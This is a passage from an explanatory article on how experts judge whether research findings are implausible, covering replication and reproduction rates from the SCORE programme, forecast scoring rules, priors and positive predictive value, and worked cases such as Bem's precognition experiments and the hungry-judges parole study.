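# How experts detect implausible research findings, and whether AI models can learn to do it

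## What makes a finding implausible, and how a judgment of it is scored

Plausibility assessment means judging whether a research finding is likely to be true before anyone has repeated the study. Peer reviewers do it when they read a manuscript, and clinicians do it when they decide whether a new trial should change how they treat patients. Some start from what their field already knows, while others check the paper's arithmetic or ask for the raw data. Since the 2010s, researchers have measured the accuracy of these judgments by collecting forecasts about published findings and then repeating the studies. More recently, they have begun testing AI language models on the same task.

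Demand for fast assessment has grown with the volume of research. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that promotes open research, estimates that yearly output rose from just under 4 million publications in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024, with too few reviewers to keep up. Papers written partly or wholly by AI now add to the number needing review.

### Two kinds of implausibility

Experts and AI models usually judge a claim, meaning one specific finding from a paper, stated so that a new study could support or contradict it. A claim can look wrong in two different ways.

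Suppose a team reports that a single ten-minute writing exercise raised pupils' exam marks by more than a full year of teaching does. Even if nothing in the paper contradicts this, a reader may doubt it because other brief exercises have had much smaller effects, and because it is hard to see how this one could have such a large effect. Readers with different knowledge can reasonably doubt it to different degrees.

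Suppose a paper reports that 31% of its 25 participants were women. No whole number of women gives that figure, since seven out of 25 is 28% and eight is 32%. A reader can see this without knowing the subject, and the verdict is close to a yes or no. But it depends on all 25 people having answered the question about gender. If only 13 did, the figure could be correct, because four out of 13 rounds to 31%.

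A paper can have one kind of implausibility without the other. An impossible percentage may be a typo in a paper whose main claim is correct, and a paper with no arithmetic errors may make a highly improbable claim.

Doubts of the first kind are also only as reliable as the knowledge behind them. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, cite a large review of 18 hypotheses that tied particular genes to depression. The reviewers found support for none of them, although more than 1,000 articles had investigated their effects. A psychiatrist who knew that literature well would have had good reason to believe another positive result. Prior plausibility is still informative. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) lists it among features associated with higher or lower rates of failed replication, along with the complexity of the system under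 study and the noise in the measurements.

### What can be wrong, and how anyone could find out

A claim is false if it does not hold in the world. There is no master list of true and false claims, so anyone grading a judgment needs a proxy for the truth. Calling a finding credible is a weaker claim than calling it true. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) defines a credible finding as one worth taking seriously given its methods and precision.

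The usual stand-in is replication, which means testing the same claim on new data. Researchers usually call a replication successful if the effect is statistically significant and in the original direction. Nosek and Errington give three possible explanations for a failure: the original result was a false positive, the replication was a false negative, or the claim holds only under conditions that the second study did not meet. Their example is Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which showed that the vagus nerve releases a substance that slows the heart. This suggested that nerves signal by chemical means. Loewi and others later failed to repeat the experiment because of the season. He had first used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond to the substance, acetylcholine, in a way that makes the effect far harder to show. The claim was true, and it contributed to a Nobel Prize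 in 1936.

False negatives also arise by chance, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If 100 claims, half of them true, are each tested in a replication with a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, about five of the 50 true claims will fail to replicate. With the conventional 5% significance threshold, about one of the 50 false claims will replicate in the original direction. A forecaster who knew which claims were true, and predicted that only those would replicate, would still be wrong about six times in 100.

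The label also depends on how a project defines a successful replication. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 measures from large replication projects and the methodological literature, each suited to a different question. Some projects check whether the confidence intervals of the two studies overlap. A small, imprecise replication passes this test easily because its interval is so wide. The National Academies committee considered the significance criterion restrictive and unreliable when used alone, and preferred to assess how similar the two sets of results are. Most forecasting studies still use the significance criterion because it gives a clear yes or no.

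Reproduction is a narrower check, in which another analyst repeats the same analysis on the same data to see whether they get the reported numbers. If not, the authors may have made a mistake or described their steps in too little detail to follow. Numbers that reproduce can still be wrong, because rerunning the authors' code repeats any error in it, and results from invented data reproduce perfectly. Robustness checks go further by varying the analysis within reasonable limits while keeping the same data.

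Honest error and fabrication differ from all of these because they concern how the finding came about. The same action can be either one, depending on intent, which is why the National Academies committee calls them hard to tell apart in practice. The US rule on research with Public Health Service support also depends on intent. It covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but not honest error or differences of opinion, as Report on Research Compliance (2024) described it. An institution must show that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. A reader who has only the paper can rarely show any of that, but can show that the numbers are impossible or the data odd.

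To test whether people or programs can find errors, researchers often plant one in a paper. They alter a sample size or reverse a comparison, then count how many readers notice. The experimenter then knows exactly where one error is. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones authors make themselves. The paper may also have already contained real mistakes, and a reader who reports one of those is marked down for a false alarm.

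Retraction, the formal withdrawal of a paper by a journal, is the usual evidence of fabrication, but it matches fabrication only loosely. Guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, list honest error, naïve mistakes and misconduct as possible sources of the unreliable content that retraction is meant to flag. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE's newer guidance also recommends retraction where nobody can verify who wrote the article, or where the authors did not disclose their use of AI. A paper retracted on those grounds may contain a correct finding. Many papers with real mistakes are never retracted, because a correction is enough for a small error that leaves the conclusions standing, according to the workflow in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics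 updates retraction guidelines*. Fabricated papers that nobody has caught are also missing from the retraction record. A fabricated study can even make a true claim, since someone who invents data has good reason to invent the result that readers expect, and a later team may well find the same result honestly.

### The SCORE programme

Researchers could mostly only guess how these checks relate to one another until a single programme ran several of them on claims from one large sample. That programme, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The psychologist Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, explained the motive in an interview with Brown (2026), *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed*. He said that replications are slow and expensive, so even a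 reasonably valid automated indicator would help people decide where to look more closely.

Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results, which came out in April 2026. The 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields including criminology, economics, psychology and sociology. They also gathered forecasts from people and automated methods of which claims would replicate. The people were reasonably accurate, but none of the automated methods was consistently so.

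Tyner and 291 co-authors ran the replications, testing 274 claims from 164 papers. The organisers describe these attempts as high-powered in the Center for Open Science's *SCORE* overview. By the significance criterion, 49% of the papers replicated. The effects were also smaller, with a correlation of 0.10 in the replications compared with 0.25 in the original studies, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, which fell from about 6% to 1%. This is in line with the median loss of more than 80% that the Center for Open Science reports.

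Because effects can shrink that much, some claims that "failed" to reach significance in a replication may be right about the direction of an effect but badly exaggerate its size. A study of 164 people, for example, has a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but only about a one in four chance of detecting 0.10. The success rate also varies with the definition of success. Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, note that it ranges from 28.6% to 74.8% for the same 274 results. The 49% is a fair summary under the most common definition, but it doesn't measure the share of social science that is true.

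For the reproduction study, Miske and 127 co-authors started from 600 papers and found data available for only 24%. Of the 143 papers they tested, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. The Center for Open Science reports that papers were more likely to reproduce when their authors had shared more. Where both data and code were available, 91% reproduced approximately and 77% precisely. Where the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census files, the figures were 38% and 11%. So some of the failures probably reflect missing instructions rather than wrong numbers. Nobody knows whether the papers without accessible data would reproduce.

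Aczel and 490 co-authors gave each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who received the same data and question and chose their own methods. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the original conclusion. (This matches the 74% for reproduction only by coincidence, since that figure is a share of papers.) Another 24% ended with no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% with the opposite effect. Estimates of the effect's size matched the original much less often. Only 34% of reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate, and 57% came within 0.2.

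*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that papers that do well on one of these tests also do well on the others. The three correlations between the measures were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Even at the highest correlation, one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in another. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because the team chose claims for robustness testing partly on whether they had reproduced. Fields also ranked differently on replication and reproduction. Education had the highest estimated replication rate, 63%, and the lowest reproduction rate, 25%, while economics had the lowest replication rate, 43%, and nearly the highest reproduction rate, 70%. The intervals around the two replication rates overlap widely, so the ranking of fields is not very reliable.

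The weak relation is understandable, because a finding can pass one check and fail another. A chance pattern in one sample of 80 students will reproduce every time an analyst reruns the code, but will vanish in the next 80 students. A paper can also report a real effect even though its data have been lost. Chance errors in yes-or-no outcomes also pull correlations towards zero, so the underlying relation may be somewhat stronger than the measured one. Anyone who wants to measure skill at spotting bad findings therefore needs to define "bad" first, because a reader who is good at predicting replication may be no good at finding errors.

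### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcome is fixed, the judgment needs a number too. The common practice is to ask for a probability that the claim will replicate and to compare it with what happened, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure. Take four claims:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | On the right side of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | no |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | yes |
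| 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | no |

Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5, which here is two of four, or 50%. It is easy to understand but ignores how confident each forecast is, so 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. It also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that replicate. If 90% of claims replicate, a forecaster who always says "yes" scores 90% without assessing any single claim. With a base rate near one half, as in SCORE, the same strategy scores only about 50%.

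The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. In the example it is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.2125. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well forecasts rank successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The successes here had forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4, and the failures had 0.6 and 0.3. Of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving all four forecasts would not change the AUC, because their order would stay the same. But the Brier score would rise to 0.278, which is worse than the score for forecasting 0.5 every time.

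That difference is one of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. An analyst checks it by sorting many forecasts into bins by probability. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 65% of the claims given between 0.6 and 0.7 should replicate. In the example, the two higher forecasts average 0.7 and the two lower ones average 0.35, but one claim in each pair replicated. An overconfident forecaster would produce this pattern, though four claims are far too few to tell.

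The Brier score has a property that makes it popular for this work: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability. Suppose the forecaster believes that a claim will replicate with probability p and states q. With probability p the squared gap will be (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it will be q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

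The last term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than p makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.2725 if they report 0.95. Scoring by the plain gap, without squaring it, lacks this property. A forecaster who believes 0.7 would then expect a gap of 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 1, so they would score best by claiming to be certain.

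The Brier score for a set of claims splits into three parts, which the Center for Open Science calls calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is largest when half the claims replicate. Resolution is the extent to which replication rates differ between claims with high and low forecasts. Higher resolution lowers the score, and calibration errors raise it. Suppose that 49% of claims replicate. A forecaster who says 0.49 every time is perfectly calibrated, has no resolution, and scores 0.2499. A second forecaster sorts the claims into two equal halves, gives one half 0.70 and the other 0.28, and is exactly right about both rates. That forecaster is correct on 71% of claims but still scores 0.206. A fall from 0.25 to 0.21 is therefore a substantial gain when about half of all claims replicate.

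## Estimating how likely the claim was before the study

A reader who doubts that a ten-minute writing exercise could beat a year of teaching is relying on a prior, the probability that a claim is true before anyone knows the study's result. The reader sets the prior by choosing a reference class, a group of comparable claims with known outcomes, and taking the share that turned out to be true. The reader then updates the prior based on how much more often a study like this one would give the observed result if the claim were true than if it were false.

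The choice of reference class can matter more than any later step in the estimate. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) assumes a prior of 50% for a large randomised trial of a treatment. For a study that scans 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, he expects about ten real links, so the prior for any one variant is 1 in 10,000. Most claims lie somewhere between these and belong to several classes at once. The claim about the writing exercise could be classed with brief psychological interventions, classroom programmes or studies of exam marks. The cases in a narrow class resemble the claim more closely, but there are fewer of them, and no rule settles which class to use.

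Replication rates are unsuitable as priors because they already reflect the original studies' results. The 49% replication rate in SCORE comes from papers that had mostly reported positive results, so someone who starts from 49% and then updates on the original study's significant result counts that result twice.

### From the prior to the positive predictive value

Updating on a significant result takes two more numbers. Power is the chance that the study finds a significant effect if the claim is true. The significance level, α, is the chance that it finds one if the claim is false. Together with the prior they give the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of significant findings that are true:

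PPV = (power × prior) / (power × prior + α × (1 − prior))

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims with a prior of 8.8%, a power of 80% and the usual α of 5%. About 70 of the 88 true claims and 46 of the 912 false ones give a significant result, so about 61% of the 116 significant findings are true. Many people read "p < 0.05" as a 95% chance that the claim is true, which would be far too confident here.

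Suppose another team repeats one of these studies with 90% power. If the claim is false, the replication still has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the original direction (half of the 5%, because a chance result can go either way). With 61% as the new prior, the same formula gives the claim about a 98% chance of being true if the replication succeeds and about a 14% chance if it fails.

The update is easier to calculate with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The first significant result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, whatever the prior was. A successful replication multiplies them by 0.90/0.025 = 36, and a failed one by 0.10/0.975, or about 0.1.

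All of this assumes that researchers report what they find. Ioannidis adds a bias term, u, for the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers nevertheless report as positive, for example after trying several outcomes. If R is the prior odds and β is 1 − power, then

PPV = ([1 − β]R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

With u = 0.10, the 46 false positives in the example become about 132, while the true positives rise only from 70 to 72, so the PPV drops from 61% to 35%. Bias does the most harm when the prior is low, because more of the tested claims are false and can become false positives. For the schizophrenia variants, at 60% power and without bias, a barely significant result raises the probability that the association is real from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. With bias, it rises to only 4.4 in 10,000. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published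 Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of 166 gene–disease associations that had each been studied at least three times, of which only six replicated consistently.

The formula is uncontroversial, but the conclusion in Ioannidis's title depends on its inputs. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, pointed out that only designs given a prior of at least 50% reached a PPV of 50%. They also objected that the bias term stops any study from being convincing. The algebra partly supports them. As a study grows and both error rates approach zero, the PPV approaches R/(R + u). With a prior of 8.8% and u = 0.10, that limit is 49%, so even a study with error rates of zero could not make the claim more likely true than false.

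In a reply under the same title, Ioannidis (2007) defended the ceiling as a useful feature of the model and argued that the PPV probably stays below 50% in most non-randomised, smaller-scale research even without bias. A ceiling makes sense if the bias is built into how a team works, since a bigger sample won't remove it. But u is a guess, and a different guess can reverse the conclusion about a whole field.

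### Priors inferred from market prices

Priors are usually guesses. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) derived them from psychologists' bets. The psychologists traded contracts that paid $1 if a published finding replicated, so a contract's price can serve as the probability of replication.

The prior can be calculated backwards from the market price. For example, suppose a replication with 90% power is priced at $0.556. If the claim is true with probability q, the chance of success is 0.9q + 0.025(1 − q), and setting this equal to 0.556 gives q = 61%. If the first study had 80% power and an α of 5%, reversing the PPV formula then gives a prior of 8.8%. Dreber and colleagues did this for 44 claims from three leading psychology journals, using figures for each study's power and significance level.

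| Stage | Median probability that the claim is true | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first study | 8.8% | 0.7% to 66% |
| After its positive result | 56% | 10% to 97% |
| After a successful replication (16 claims) | 98% | 93.0% to 99.2% |
| After a failed replication (25 claims) | 6.3% | 0.1% to 80% |

Three replications were unfinished. Dreber and colleagues plausibly suggest that the priors are low because top journals prefer surprising findings. If so, 8.8% is a poor default for the routine hypotheses that fill most journals.

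Nobody asked the traders what they would have believed before the original study, so their prior has to be inferred from the market price, and the result depends heavily on the study's assumed power. If the original study in the example had 20% power instead of 80%, the same price would imply a prior of 28%. The prices were also somewhat too high, averaging 55% when 39% of the completed replications succeeded.

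### What the p-value adds

Goodman and Greenland also objected that Ioannidis's calculation uses only the fact that a result was significant, as does the worked example. This ignores the further information in the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Ioannidis replied that one can put any p-value into his equations in place of α. But that still treats a study with p = 0.01 as if the researchers had learned only that p was 0.01 or less.

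In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) used a finding's exact p-value to estimate its chance of replicating. They first estimated how large true effects typically were in three fields, using the test statistics of original studies and correcting for selective publication. They could then calculate, for any p-value, how often a new study of the same size would be significant in the same direction.

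| Field | Chance at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.005 | p-value needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 25% | 40% | 46% | 0.00006 |
| Psychology | 22% | 37% | 44% | 0.00005 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 10% | 23% | 33% | 0.0001 |

These chances are low even for honest research. If the true effect were as large as an estimate with p = 0.05, a repeat study with the same sample size would find a significant result half the time. But most estimates that are barely significant overstate the true effect, so the real chance is lower. Larger samples raise it. At p = 0.05, the chance is 34% for randomised trials in economics and 43% to 50% for observational studies, which tend to have much larger samples.

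Vu and Faridani attribute the low rates to low power rather than publication bias. If journals select on the p-value alone, they treat all studies with p = 0.05 alike, so selection changes how many of those studies get published but not the size of their true effects. Dreber and colleagues suspect that editors also prefer surprising claims, which would weaken the argument. Still, the model predicted replication outcomes about as well as prediction markets did. After adjustment for the replicators' larger samples, its Brier score on 70 replications was 0.216, against 0.220 for the markets.

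A true claim can fail to replicate, so a 25% chance of replicating does not mean a 75% chance of being false. In experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A successful replication of the same size cuts this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. In the worked example, a failed replication lowered the probability that the claim was true from 61% to 14%, because the replication had 90% power and a true claim would seldom have failed. The failure of a small replication is much weaker evidence against a claim.

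### The dispute over precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that appeared to show people responding to events that had not happened yet. In one, 100 people guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or right of a screen before the computer had placed it. For erotic pictures they were right 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of 0.01. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results on one-sided tests.

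In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) replied that precognition had a very low prior probability. Nobody had a mechanism for it, and casinos make money, which suggests that gamblers can't foresee results. A gambler who could call red or black correctly 53.1% of the time, starting with €100 and betting €10 a spin, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. To illustrate the effect of a low prior, they set it at 10⁻²⁰. Evidence that favoured precognition 19 to 1 would then raise its probability to only 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

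They also argued that Bem's evidence was weak whatever the prior. They measured its strength with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. This is the number that multiplies the prior odds, like the 16 and 36 above. Of ten key tests, one favoured precognition by more than 3 to 1 and three favoured chance by that much. The other six gave little evidence either way.

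Bem, Utts and Johnson criticised that calculation in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* Calculating a Bayes factor requires an assumption about how large the effect would probably be if it existed. Wagenmakers and colleagues used a default setting that put a 57% probability on effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, but the effects in Bem's experiments averaged 0.22. Finding a small effect counts against a hypothesis that predicts large ones. Bem and colleagues instead assumed a 90% probability that any effect was no larger than 0.5, in line with other psychology experiments. With that assumption, the combined Bayes factor for the nine experiments rose from 0.63, slightly against precognition, to 13,669 in favour.

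Bem and colleagues have the better argument on effect sizes. But using their figure, a reader with a prior of 1 in 1,000 would move to 93%, while one who started at 10⁻²⁰ would move only to about 10⁻¹⁶. The figure also counts as evidence only if Bem settled his analyses in advance, which Wagenmakers and colleagues doubted. The first experiment had also tested neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones produced an effect. Bem and colleagues answered that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set. But if there is even a 1% chance that flexible analysis would produce such a run of successes without precognition, the run can't favour precognition by more than 100 to 1, however small the p-values are.

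Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) treats parapsychology as a kind of placebo group for science. If psychic phenomena do not exist, the field's steady flow of positive results shows how often ordinary methods find effects that are not there. Ioannidis makes the same point about any "null field", meaning a field with nothing to discover, where the published effects measure the field's bias. This inference works only for someone who already thinks the phenomena are unlikely, because a believer would read the same results as discoveries.

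### Plausibility in medicine

Homeopathy may be medicine's nearest equivalent. A common "30C" remedy is diluted 1 to 100 thirty times, a total factor of 10⁶⁰, so a dose is very unlikely to contain a single molecule of the starting substance. Yet when Klaus Linde and colleagues pooled 89 placebo-controlled trials in *The Lancet* in 1997, the odds of a good outcome were more than twice as high with homeopathy as with placebo. Someone who looked only at the pooled result would have concluded that homeopathy worked.

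Eight years later, in the same journal, Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 homeopathy trials with 110 matched trials of conventional medicine. Smaller and lower-quality trials reported bigger benefits in both groups. In the larger, better-conducted trials, conventional treatments still had a clear effect, but the result for homeopathy was compatible with placebo. Critics later showed that the homeopathy result depended on which trials counted as large. The trials are therefore less decisive than either side might like, and any conclusion depends heavily on the prior probability that homeopathy works.

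The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, warned against relying too heavily on such priors. In a 1965 lecture on how to tell causes from mere associations, he included biological plausibility among the things to consider, but said that nobody could demand it, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. Doctors had used aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

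His warning applies most strongly to claims that only lack a known mechanism. Homeopathy is less plausible than that, because its highest dilutions could work only if a good deal of well-tested chemistry were wrong. A reader who calls a claim implausible should therefore say whether it lacks a known mechanism or contradicts well-tested science.

### When the prior protects a mistake

The most serious objection to using a prior is that experts can use it to dismiss anything they don't already believe. In the early 1980s, most gastroenterologists blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and many thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in most of their ulcer patients. Many specialists did not believe it was the cause. Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach.

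Some of the early doubt was reasonable, because the bacteria might have colonised tissue that was already damaged. A series of trials resolved this doubt, because ulcers rarely returned in patients whose infection doctors had cleared. In 1994, about a decade after the first reports, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

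Experiments on how scientists judge evidence suggest that this also happens outside gastroenterology. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) summarises a 1993 study in which Jonathan Koehler sent a made-up telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. Some versions had good methods and some bad, and the results were either positive or negative. About 110 people replied. Both groups rated the study more highly when its result agreed with their beliefs. The sceptics showed this tendency slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance.

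Journal reviewers have done the same when making real decisions. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results, and found a strong bias against results that contradicted the reviewer's own view. Training may not help much, since Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, reported that beliefs about a hypothesis swayed psychological scientists more than they swayed undergraduates.

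It can be rational to think less of a study because of its result. If a kitchen scale shows that an apple weighs nine kilos, you should conclude that the scale is broken. Bem conceded that a reader with a low prior might reasonably suspect a hidden flaw before believing in precognition. But a reader who marks down the methods because the result is unlikely, and then combines the weakened evidence with the same low prior, has used the prior twice. With a prior of 10%, a result that should multiply the odds by 16 raises the probability of the claim to 64%. If the reader multiplies the odds by only 4 because the result seems unlikely, the probability rises to only 31%.

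One remedy is to judge a study's methods before seeing its result. *Of preferences and priors* describes four studies (4,010 participants) that used such blind judgments of politically relevant research as a benchmark. People who already knew the result judged the methods differently from this benchmark, and what they wanted to be true biased them independently of what they believed.

The prior and the reference class behind it should also be written down before the result is known. In McDiarmid (2021), 1,096 psychologists estimated the size of an effect, and the chance that it was more than trivial, before they saw the results of large replications, so that one could check whether they changed their minds enough. A written prior can still be wrong, and Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference* that the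 answers can depend on which experts one asks and how. But writing it down lets other people see the number and dispute it.

Estimating the prior also lets readers say in advance what would change their minds. For someone who starts at 1%, one significant study with 80% power raises the probability of the claim to 14%. A successful replication with 90% power raises it to 85%, and a second raises it above 99%, provided that all three studies are free of bias. That reader can commit to accepting the claim after two good replications. Similarly, Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated that if Bem's first result on precognition held up in a strictly confirmatory experiment with about 2,000 participants, it would overcome even a prior of 10⁻²⁰. Someone whose prior is exactly zero can't make such a commitment, because no amount of data will change that prior.

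## Comparing the size of the effect with what is known

A reader can accept that an effect exists and still doubt that it is as large as reported. For example, a ten-minute writing exercise may well help pupils a little, but a gain equal to a year of teaching is hard to believe. Judging the size of an effect usually takes less guesswork than setting a prior, because researchers have already measured many effects well enough to use for comparison. Yet Funder and Ozer (2019) noted that psychologists rarely discussed how to tell whether an effect is large.

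### Putting the result on a common scale

To compare results in different units, researchers often convert them to Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group 64% of the time when d is 0.5 and 92% of the time when d is 2.

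The reader then compares the reported effect with one of known size. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest comparing the effect of a classroom programme with the rise in test scores over a year of school. For anything that affects lifespan, they suggest a rough upper bound of about eight years, the loss from heavy smoking. A study reporting that skipping breakfast shortens life by ten years would look implausible, because the effect would be larger than that of heavy smoking.

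It also helps to ask how many people the treatment could have affected, because the average effect includes everyone for whom it did nothing. Gelman and colleagues start with the effect of a treatment that works as intended. They halve it because the treatment will work less well for many people, then halve it again because they assume half of people don't respond at all. The average effect is then a quarter of the one they started with. For marketing, they assume that 90% of people ignore the message, rather than half, so the average effect is a twentieth.

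They are sceptical of a trial's estimate that an early-childhood programme raised adult earnings by 42%. By the rule of a quarter, the programme would have had to raise earnings by 168% where it worked as intended. The rule is only a default, but the required increase would still be 84% if every child had responded.

*Impossible hypotheses and effect size limits* (van Tilburg and van Tilburg, 2023) shows that some effect sizes are mathematically impossible because correlations constrain one another. For example, if two anxiety questionnaires correlate at 0.9 and one of them has no correlation with exam marks, the other's correlation with exam marks can't exceed 0.44, the square root of 1 − 0.9².

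### The hungry judges

The best-known use of this check concerns parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. Danziger and colleagues speculated that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then took the easier option of saying no.

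Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converted a drop in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% into a standardised effect. The odds fall from 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, a ratio of about 35. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by √3/π gives d = 1.96. The result is sensitive to the final rate, and 10% instead of 5% would give d = 1.55, but both effects are huge.

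In experiments, mental fatigue of this kind has had far smaller effects. Glöckner cites a meta-analysis that put them between −0.10 and 0.25 after correcting for publication bias, and a replication in 23 laboratories that found 0.04. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, compared Glöckner's figure with the height difference between 21-year-old Dutch men and women, about 13 centimetres, which is also a d of about 2. He then searched a review of social psychology for effects of similar size. He found only a few, and they were close to truisms. For example, personality is stable over time (1.76), and juries usually reach the verdict most members favoured at the start (1.62).

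Lakens also argued that if hunger impaired people this much, they would have noticed long ago. Schools would not teach just before lunch, doctors would not schedule surgery then, and driving at that hour would be illegal. He concluded that readers should dismiss the finding unless its authors can explain how such a large effect could arise. That conclusion is too strong if "the finding" means the pattern in the rulings, which could have other causes. But his reasoning is a good argument against hunger or fatigue as the whole explanation.

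Glöckner proposed a more ordinary cause, that judges may avoid starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average, compared with 5.21 for unfavourable ones. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling. The simulated judge made no errors and worked in sessions of up to an hour. If the next case would run over, the judge took a break and heard it afterwards.

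With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. So only about 13% of the cases the judge could still hear were favourable (0.36 × 0.12 = 0.04, against 0.64 × 0.46 = 0.29). The approval rate therefore falls towards the end of a session even though the judge never gets tired. The rate is higher at the start of the next session because the postponed cases are more often favourable.

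The simulated approval rate started at about 45% instead of 65%, and Glöckner estimated that time management could explain a fall of only 15 to 45 percentage points. The larger falls also require the judge to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew no details of upcoming cases. Other critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, usually went last.

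Two of the original authors later helped collect new data from the same setting. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, found that the approval rate in 804 rulings fell from 60% to around 30%. Converted in the same way, this drop gives a d of about 0.7, roughly a third of the original figure. The researchers suggest that the earlier drop may have been steeper because the original analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session. Glöckner's simulations had shown that this omission exaggerates the decline.

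Meier and colleagues found little support for the rest of his explanation. Cases early in a session were not noticeably longer than later ones, and the decline remained when they excluded the last cases. Later prisoners had lawyers less often, but the decline also remained when they controlled for this. Lakens was therefore right to doubt the size of the effect, but its cause is still disputed.

### Measuring the largest effect an outcome can show

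Comparisons with familiar effects leave room for argument because the outcomes can be as different as parole rulings and heights. In 2021 the psychologist Joseph Hilgard proposed a more direct test, called a maximal positive control. The experimenter keeps the outcome measure from the doubtful study but uses a much stronger treatment, one whose effect should be obvious. If the reported effect was even larger than this one, despite the subtler treatment, something is probably wrong with the original study.

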